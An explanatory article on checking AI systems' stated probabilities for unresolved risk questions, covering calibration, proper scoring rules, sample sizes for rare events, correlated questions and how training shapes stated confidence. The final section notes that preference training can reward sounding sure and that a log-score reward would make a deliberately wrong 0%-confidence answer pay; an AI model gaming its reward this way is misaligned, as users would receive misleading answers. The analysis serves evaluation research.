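# Can an AI System's Stated Confidence on Unresolved Technical Risk Questions Be Checked?

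## What is being checked when a system states a confidence?

AI systems built on large language models now answer questions about technical risk, such as whether an attack would succeed or how likely a disaster is by a given year. Many of these systems state their confidence as a probability, or as a range of values when the answer is a quantity. The usual way to check a forecaster's confidence is to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened, as meteorologists have done for generations. For many risk questions, the outcome would come too late to be useful, and for some, no single event could show whether the stated confidence was right. Researchers then use substitutes, such as the system's record on questions with known answers or its agreement with specialists. How useful a substitute is depends on what researchers hoped to learn from the outcomes.

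*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a study of AI risk estimates, opens with a question much like this one: how likely is a criminal group with a given AI model to succeed in a ransomware attack on a regional hospital? (Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays.) The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) included a question with a deadline: will AI cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? It was answered by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

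Suppose an AI system answers 20% to the hospital question and 60% to the 2050 question. These are different kinds of number, though they look alike, and the difference determines what evidence could count against each.

### Four kinds of unresolved question

A question resolves when its answer becomes known under criteria fixed beforehand. Unresolved questions differ in when, or whether, they will resolve.

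Some risk questions resolve soon. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, and its figure for 2026 will settle any forecast of that year's total. If a system gave a 70% chance that losses would pass $25 billion, evaluators could use the published figure to score that forecast, and they could build a track record from a few hundred such questions. The figure cannot show that 70% was the right probability. Losses of $24 billion would count only slightly against the forecast, since a forecaster who says 70% expects to miss three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

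The 2050 question could resolve "yes" as early as next month, but it cannot resolve "no" before the end of 2050. The experts in the survey also gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 31% chance of a "yes" by 2035, so on the experts' own figures the question will probably still be open then. A tally in 2035 of the resolved questions of this type would include only those that came out "yes", which is a badly skewed sample. The question will also provide only one outcome by which to judge the forecasts. If the event happened in 2033, the superforecasters' 70% would look better than the public's 35%, while if it had not happened by the end of 2050, the public's forecast would look better. Neither outcome would be very surprising on any of the three medians.

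The wording of the criteria also matters, because an outcome settles the question as written, which may differ from the concern that prompted it. The same survey included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because the company had already released them.

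A conditional forecast also can't be checked if its condition never comes true. The median expert in the survey put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 (one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years) at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if it is rapid. If progress turns out slow, later events can't test the 5% forecast. According to *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the forecasting platform Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives conditional questions a third possible resolution, "None", in addition to yes and no.

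A conditional forecast poses a further difficulty even when its condition is met. Suppose a system gives a high probability of a major cyberattack if a government restricts an AI model. The forecast may be right simply because governments restrict models when attacks are already likely, in which case a minister could not learn from it whether restrictions cause or prevent attacks. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes observationally correct forecasts, which describe what accompanies the condition, from counterfactually correct ones, which describe what would happen if someone brought the condition about. Ordinary scoring methods, applied when the condition is met, single out the observationally correct forecast, although a decision-maker usually needs the counterfactually correct one.

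The hospital question is none of these kinds. It concerns a latent rate, a probability under specified conditions that no single event can reveal. Suppose a criminal group uses the AI model in question to attack a regional hospital next spring and gets in. That could happen whether the success rate is 5% or 90%. The success favours the higher figure, but it leaves nearly the whole range open, as Lorenz and Fritz point out for latent quantities in general. The real attack will also differ from the specified one. For example, the group may be more skilled, or the hospital may have better backups. The question also has no resolution date, and the analyst who wrote it can change its assumptions and ask for a new estimate at any time.

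### Calibration, and what it leaves out

When people ask whether a stated confidence is any good, most have calibration in mind, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 10% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability occur. In symbols, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the forecaster uses, where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

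Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and it is easier to achieve than it sounds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which of its answers to trust.

In a hypothetical case, criminals attack 100 hospitals and break into 20. One system gives every hospital a 20% chance of a break-in. Another gives 60% for 20 hospitals, of which 12 are broken into, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 are. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a health ministry decide where to spend its security budget, because the first gives every hospital the base rate, the overall frequency of break-ins.

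So a check needs to reward telling cases apart as well as matching frequencies. The most widely used measure that does both is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Here are the scores for five invented forecasts, each of whether a named company will suffer a data breach within the year, next to those of a forecaster who gives the base rate of 40% every time.

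| Company | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap for a constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | **0.142** | **0.240** |

The forecast for company B accounts for most of the system's error, but the system still scores much better than the base rate. Exaggerating its confidence by rounding every forecast to 0 or 1 would have eliminated four of the five gaps, but the gap for company B would have grown to a full point, raising the average to 0.20.

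Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked a similar example with ten real forecasts of rain, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and halving his scores converts them to the modern scale. He also warned that good calibration, a close match between forecast and observed frequencies, is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

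Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to shade their answers. Later statisticians made the idea precise. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than by reporting its actual probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let *q* be the probability of the event and *f* the stated forecast:

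expected score = *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*²
= (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster has no control over *q*(1 − *q*). The other term, (*f* − *q*)², is zero when *f* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so stating *q* is the only best policy. If *q* is the forecaster's own probability, the proof shows that forecasters expect their best score when they report honestly. *q* can also be the true probability, in which case (*f* − *q*)² is exactly how much the forecaster's error adds to the penalty on average.

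A proper score identifies the better forecaster on average over many forecasts, but it may pick the wrong one on a single forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with the roll of a die. The correct probability of a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, that correct forecast scores 0.69, while a foolish forecast of 90% scores 0.01, where lower is better. Over many rolls, the correct forecast averages 0.14 and the foolish one 0.68.

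The Brier score also splits into parts that measure calibration and discrimination separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out this split, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973. The score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely cases from unlikely ones, plus a term fixed by the base rate. Murphy called the credit "resolution", but "discrimination" is a safer word because the credit has nothing to do with the resolution of a question. For the 100 hospitals, the base-rate term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the miscalibration penalty is zero for both systems. The system that always gives 20% gets no credit and scores 0.16. The system that varies its answer gets a credit of 0.04 and scores 0.12.

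Real confidence measures show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of measuring a language model's confidence, including asking the model to state it in words and checking how often its repeated answers agree. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement, too close to separate statistically. Yet the agreement measure had more than double the discrimination, a difference the calibration figures alone would not show. The exact ratio should be treated with some caution because the pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each measure.

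### Three claims that a check might support

Someone checking the system's answer of 20% to the hospital question might want to establish that 20% is right, that the system's numbers are reliable on questions of this kind, or that the system is better than whatever they would otherwise use. People easily confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is quite different.

The hardest claim to support is that the number is right. For the hospital question, it would mean that if the same group attacked the same sort of hospital many times under the same conditions, about a fifth of the attempts would succeed. Checking this directly would require rerunning events from the same starting point, which nobody can do with real attacks but researchers can do in a computer simulation. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated cities from an open-source version of the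 game SimCity, gave language models a written report on each city, and asked for the probability of later events. They then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same point with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event occurred gave them *q*, so they could score forecasts of the less extreme events directly by (*f* − *q*)². For 940 rare events, with a true probability of 5% or less, they used a logarithmic measure of the same kind. All 24 models overestimated the rare events. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The team mostly ran the models at low reasoning settings, and the size of the error depended on how the question was asked, so these figures don't show how well the models would forecast at higher settings.

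Even the meaning of "right" is in doubt for the 2050 question. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) addresses the general problem of assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. Its argument can be adapted to a group of patients, half of them certain to survive five years and half certain to die, where no feasible analysis of the medical records can tell the halves apart. A predictor that gives every patient 50% fits everything anyone could observe, although each patient's true probability is 0 or 1, so outcomes cannot show which description is correct. Dwork and colleagues conclude that one cannot hope to recover the exact probabilities from outcomes, and propose instead that a predictor should be one that observation fails to refute. This standard is demanding when there are many patients, but the 2050 question will have only one outcome, so almost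 any forecast short of certainty meets it.

A system's record can support a more modest claim, that its stated confidence is reliable on questions of a certain kind, but this depends on which questions count as the same kind. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a system and a set of questions together, and that a system calibrated on the whole set can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it. Suppose a system gives 30% to every question in a test, half of them about elections and half about cyberattacks. If half of the election events happen and a tenth of the attacks succeed, the system is perfectly calibrated overall but overstates the risk threefold on cyberattacks. Anyone who wants to rely on the 20% for the hospital therefore has to say which questions resemble the hospital question, and defend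 that choice.

The comparative claim is the least demanding. Statisticians often express it as a skill score, the share of the reference forecast's error that the system removes. In the table above, with the base rate as the reference, that is 1 − 0.142/0.240, or about 41%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions, since some sets of questions are easier than others. The choice of reference matters just as much, because a system that beats the base rate may still lose to a panel of security specialists. A poorly calibrated system may also beat a rough guess, which could be the only alternative that a small hospital can afford.

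When outcomes are not available, most of the evidence used instead concerns the system's reliability and how it compares with alternatives. A good record on past attacks supports the claim that the system is reliable on similar questions, and a contest with experts on the same questions supports a claim about who does better. These results don't test the 20% estimate directly, but they give some reason to rely on it, and how strong that reason is depends on how closely the hospital question resembles the test questions.

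### Tests that a reliable system must pass

One way to test a system's reliability on questions that have no answers yet is to check necessary conditions, which any reliable system would meet whatever the right answers turn out to be. The simplest come from the rules of probability. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same one. At least one of those numbers is wrong, and we can know this before the election. Lorenz and Fritz also use necessary conditions to test panels of AI systems, which must be accurate on similar questions with known answers and respond sensibly to evidence.

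If every reliable system passes a test, failing it shows that a system is unreliable, but passing it doesn't show that a system is reliable. For example, a forecaster can avoid contradicting itself on a question and its opposite by answering 50% to both, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that a forecaster can pass a standard calibration check while issuing wrong forecasts. The paper simulated 10,000 daily values of a quantity like temperature, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre moved from day to day. One forecaster knew the centre and issued exactly the right curve. Another ignored it and issued the same wide curve every day. A third mixed the right curve with a copy shifted to one side, and a fourth issued a curve that was wrong every day, either off-centre or too wide. All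 four passed the check, which looks at whether the outcomes fall evenly across the forecast curves, with a tenth of them in each tenth. The paper recommends also comparing sharpness and preferring, among calibrated forecasters, the one whose curves are most concentrated.

Passing a test is still evidence that a system is reliable, and it is stronger evidence when unreliable systems are less likely to pass. For example, someone might start with a 50% probability that a system is reliable and know that every reliable system passes a certain test. If 80% of unreliable systems also pass, a pass raises that probability only to 56%. If 10% of them pass, it rises to 91%. In practice, failing doesn't always prove that a system is unreliable, because most tests use a limited number of questions and a reliable system can do badly by chance. Chance could explain a poor score on 20 questions, but not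 a flat contradiction between two answers.

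## How many outcomes would it take to test a stated probability?

If chance can explain a poor score on 20 questions, a test needs more questions than that. How many it needs depends mostly on how small the stated probability is, and the probabilities stated for disasters are usually small.

Suppose an AI system gives a certain kind of attack a 1% chance of success, and the true rate is 3%. A hospital group that relied on the stated rate would suffer three times as many break-ins as it planned for. But at either rate nearly every attack fails, so most outcomes do little to show which figure is right.

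### Three calculations for a stated 1%

Statisticians weigh two hypotheses by an evidence ratio (or likelihood ratio), which is how many times more probable the outcomes are under one than under the other. A successful attack is three times as probable at 3% as at 1%, so each success multiplies the ratio in favour of 3% by three. Each failed attack multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the unit of evidence is then the nat. One nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. If the true rate is 3%, the average attack contributes

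0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0330 − 0.0198 ≈ 0.013 nats.

A ratio of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence, which is the expected total after about 228 independent attacks. Even then, there is only a 53% chance of seeing the seven or more successes needed to push the ratio past 20 to 1. There is an 18% chance of four or fewer successes, which would slightly favour the wrong figure.

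Often the event has not occurred in any of the observed cases. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" this way therefore takes about 300 cases without an event. A true rate only slightly below 1% will rarely produce such a run. Even at a true rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%.

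Stating 1% when the truth is 3% adds only (0.01 − 0.03)², or 0.0004, to the expected Brier score, the same as stating 52% for an event with a true probability of 50%. In *Foresight Arena*, a contest for AI forecasters on prediction-market questions, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive a formula for the number of predictions needed to show that one forecaster outscores another. By that formula, it would take about 1,800 attacks in this case to have an 80% chance of showing that a forecaster who says 3% outscores one who says 1%. This is far more than 228 because the two forecasters would tie in expected score if the true rate were 2%. The outcomes therefore have to show that the rate is above 2%, which is harder than showing that 3% fits better than 1%.

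All three problems get worse as the probability shrinks. The table keeps the error threefold and changes only the size of the risk.

| Stated | True | Nats per case | Cases for an expected 20 to 1 | Event-free cases needed to say "below the stated figure" | Expected Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.154 | 20 | 29 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.013 | 228 | 299 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0013 | 2,309 | 2,995 | 0.000004 |

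Averaging scores over a mixed set of questions can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions, and scores about 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good at the others, and scores about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although a risk analyst would probably want the first.

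The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, is more sensitive here. Stating 1% instead of 3% worsens the best achievable logarithmic score by about 10%, compared with 1.4% for the Brier score. But the logarithmic score is vulnerable to mistakes in the recorded outcomes, because one wrongly recorded "yes" adds a large penalty for a forecaster who said 0.1%. Paleka and colleagues prove that, when some outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can score better by keeping its answers away from 0 and 1. They also cite error rates of 1% to 5% in one set of automatically resolved questions. If 1% of outcomes are wrong, a true rate of 1% will look like 2%, and collecting more questions of the same quality won't correct the error.

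### Questions that share a cause

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. For example, a hundred questions might cover AI progress by the end of next year in areas such as benchmark scores, new products and research tasks. If one improvement in training methods speeds up progress in all these areas, most of the questions may resolve "yes" together. A system that expected fast progress would then seem very accurate across the hundred questions, even though it had only been right about the overall pace of progress.

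If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then by a standard formula *n* questions carry as much information about the average rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones and a thousand to about ten, so adding more questions with the same shared cause hardly helps.

In practice nobody knows the correlations, so organisers have to use judgement. Metaculus names AI progress as a typical topic for highly correlated tournaments. Its example of correlated questions is a set asking whether each of 15 countries will confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The disease will either spread to many of them or stay contained, though each country still takes some skill to forecast. For its contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, Metaculus proposed giving each question in a logically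 linked group of *N* a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Under this rule, 64 questions asking which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. The formula is a rough convention, but the choice of weights can change rankings a great deal. When Metaculus applied its weights to an interim leaderboard in 2024, one AI system fell from 18th to 36th place, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

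Shared causes can also give the wrong forecaster the best score. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether a long series of later tosses will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should give each later toss a 50% chance of heads. But that forecaster will almost certainly lose to one who always says 2/3 if the later tosses favour heads, and to one who always says 1/3 if they favour tails. The 2024 US presidential election could have had the same effect on many questions about American policy in 2025. A system that simply assumed one candidate would win had a fair chance of scoring best, and its record would have looked like skill.

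Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single election or technical breakthrough affects only one period. This is good advice, but it slows the test, and the reason for collecting so many questions was to make it faster.

### Telling a good forecaster from a middling one

Finding out which of two forecasters is better may be easier than finding out whether a particular probability is right. Nikos Bosse simulated such comparisons in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. He drew true probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 and generated an outcome for each. One forecaster always stated the true probability, and others stated it with varying amounts of random error. He compared their logarithmic scores and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

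In contests of 50 questions, the perfect forecaster beat the worst forecaster 92% of the time. It beat a forecaster with half as much noise as the worst, whose answers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, only 76% of the time. Showing that a win was more than luck is harder. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the gap was statistically significant (large enough that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time) in fewer than half of the repetitions.

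*AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post that draws on this simulation, gives the 92% figure for contests of 100 questions and states that 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, would take about 200. These figures are inconsistent, because a standard approximation implies that if the perfect forecaster won 92% of 100-question contests, 80% power would take about 400 questions. With the original figure of 92% at 50 questions, the same approximation gives about 98% at 100 questions and 80% power at about 200. The 200 is sound, and the 100 appears to be an error. For the forecaster with half the noise, 80% power would take nearly 800 questions.

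Real contests are harder to judge because no forecaster is perfect and the questions are not fully independent. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared professional forecasters with the best AI system on 122 shared questions. The professionals did better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time between equally skilled forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who typically differs from a prediction market by 15 percentage points needs about 350 independent predictions to show a lead of 0.02 in Brier score over the market, and about 1,400 to show a lead of 0.01.

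Some sets of questions now reach that size. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI systems wrote and resolved, though the three agents resolving them did not agree on 131. Automation makes questions easier to produce in large numbers, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a 2050 deadline, and most of the questions it produces in bulk are about fairly ordinary events.

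### The same problem in software engineering

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. They wanted flight-control software with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to check this by running the software until it failed. The expected wait for one failure is more than 1.1 million years with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

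They also considered two ways to avoid the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. For one program in their data, the line reached the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program, each tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable software, no feasible test can justify assuming independence.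 Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together a thousand times more often than independent versions would, but whose joint failures would probably not show up in a century of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. On their analysis, a person who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing, unless the person was already confident, in which case most of the confidence comes from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other sources of confidence. For instance, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has about a 92% chance of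 succeeding next time, which leaves a chance of failure far above one in a billion. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not nearly enough.

Neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini offered a replacement test. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: lowering the requirement to a level that testing can establish, or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment. Any choice of design method for the most critical software would then have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Littlewood and Strigini mainly advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a tiny failure rate, by keeping critical functions simple and separate and adding independent safety mechanisms. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than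 once in 10,000 demands.

Later work has softened this conclusion but not overturned it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli had already allowed an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. For example, if a program receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, engineers could run the necessary tests in about 16 months.

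In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They put more weight on the chance that a program contains no faults at all, which is what proofs and careful development methods provide the most direct evidence for. If engineers are 99% sure that a program is flawless, and think that a flawed version would fail once in 1,000 demands, the overall chance of failure on a given demand is one in 100,000. Testing alone would need about 300,000 demands without a failure to support that figure. The 99% still needs a justification, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents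 are "so often wrong". Early estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle are familiar examples.

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that once a test is long enough, the main worry becomes whether the test itself can be trusted. For the hospital question, researchers could launch 300 simulated attacks on a copy of a hospital's network, and if none succeeded, they could put the success rate in the simulation below 1%. They would still have to argue that the copy resembles a working hospital, with its tired staff and forgotten passwords, and more runs would not help them show this.

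## Does the stated number report what the system expects?

An analyst can measure a language model's confidence on the same question in several ways, and the resulting numbers often differ. To estimate how likely a ransomware attack on a hospital is to succeed, the analyst can ask the model for a probability, and it might write "20%". The analyst can also ask for a yes or no a hundred times and count the answers or, with access to the model's calculations, read the probability it assigned to the word "yes".

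A system's stated number may differ from what it expects, meaning the estimate that its other behaviour depends on. For example, a system might state a 20% chance of a break-in but consistently plan a hospital's defences as if a break-in were more likely than not.

### What each method measures

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. These token probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks about confidence, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out is true of no other confidence measure. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the Montreal research organisation LawZero, explains that they give the likelihood of the text continuing in a certain way, not the likelihood that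 a claim is true. For example, a model might give "yes" a low probability simply because it would usually begin its reply with "It depends".

Repeated asking measures how consistently the model arrives at an answer. If the model answers at once, the share of "yes" answers approximates the token probability. If it reasons first, its reasoning can differ between runs, and the share measures how often that reasoning ends in "yes". Neither share is the chance that the attack succeeds. A model that puts that chance at 20% on every run should always say "no" when asked for the more likely outcome, so its share of "yes" answers would be zero.

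For the hospital question, then, the analyst has to ask for a probability, and can apply the other two methods to the number that comes back. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way of doing this with token probabilities. It takes the model's probability *P*(*d*) for each digit *d* that could follow "0." and averages the midpoints of the ranges that the digits stand for:

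*c* = Σ *P*(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05)

If a model assigns a probability of 70% to the digit 2 and 30% to the digit 6, it will usually state a confidence in the twenties. The average, *c*, is 0.37 because it includes the probability on the digit 6, which a single answer would hide. But *c* can never fall below 0.05, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% one.

In most experiments on confidence, the model answers a question with a known answer, such as a trivia question, and then gives the chance that its answer is correct. The answer to the hospital question, however, is itself a probability. A model can be 99% confident that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, but only the one-in-six chance is a forecast of the roll. Experiments with trivia therefore provide only indirect evidence about risk estimates.

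### How far the numbers agree

Early studies disagreed about which measure of a model's confidence to trust. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models rate proposed answers as true or false and used the probability a model assigned to "true" as its confidence. Correct answers tended to get higher confidence, though *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes this self-assessment as imperfect. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling.

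Newer comparisons are inconclusive. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama-3.1, with stated confidence often slightly better. The models frequently rounded their stated confidence to a multiple of 5%. This rounding does little harm on trivia, but it prevents a model from expressing the difference between 1% and 3%.

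The result can also depend on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the calibration error of stated confidence and token probability in seven models. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by confidence. On general-knowledge questions in English, the two measures did about equally well. In African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Both errors are very large, and testing only in English would not have shown that stated confidence was the worse choice.

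Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question. It was 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in most combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all of them with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same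 sensitivity.

When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right, the models' stated probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The models also favoured their own wrong answers.

A model might give poor confidence ratings because it has little information about the question, or because it uses the information it has poorly. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, separated these explanations with a method from psychology. They gave GPT-5 and two other models simple tasks, such as deciding whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence, and asked for a confidence rating on a five-point scale. They measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, then compared the result with how well an ideal observer of the same skill could have done. All three models did worse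 than the ideal observer on every task, so their ratings left out some of the information behind their answers. On the missing-word task, the model from Mistral used essentially only two of the five ratings.

### Asking the same question again

Because the software picks tokens at random, the same question can produce a different number each time. Reasoning adds to the variation, since an early assumption can change everything that follows. When Kim and Kang removed the randomness and put a model's own answer back into the prompt, its stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination. This suggests that the number is fairly stable once the answer is fixed and the randomness is removed, but a risk analyst rarely works under those conditions.

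Evidence on current models is more limited. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven and found that instability across rewordings was four times as large in the least stable model as in the most stable. Potash asked each exact prompt only once, so the results can't show how much of this instability would appear without any rewording.

An analyst can measure the variation by asking the hospital question many times in separate conversations. If ten answers average 20% and typically differ from that by 10 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 3 points. More runs would reduce the standard error, but the system's average answer could still be far from the true success rate.

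The pattern of the answers can be more useful than their average. If two-thirds of the runs gave 5% and the rest gave 50%, the average would again be 20%, though no run produced that number. The analyst would learn more by reading the reasoning to find out why the runs differ. The system may have assumed in some runs that the hospital keeps backups offline, in which case asking the hospital would help more than doing more runs. A number that stays the same across runs is not necessarily better supported, since the model may just tend to produce round figures.

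### What training does to the number

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. This training uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best when its token probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training rewards sounding sure, even when the answers are wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated before its later stages of training, which included human feedback, and less so afterwards. This was part of the background when Tian and colleagues looked for a better source of confidence in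 models trained on human feedback.

Training on correct answers can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. Developers now improve reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was.

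A proper scoring rule can correct this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then

expected reward = *p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]
= *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best by stating *q* = *p* and choosing the answer with the highest *p*. Some proper scores lack this second property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score exactly 0.

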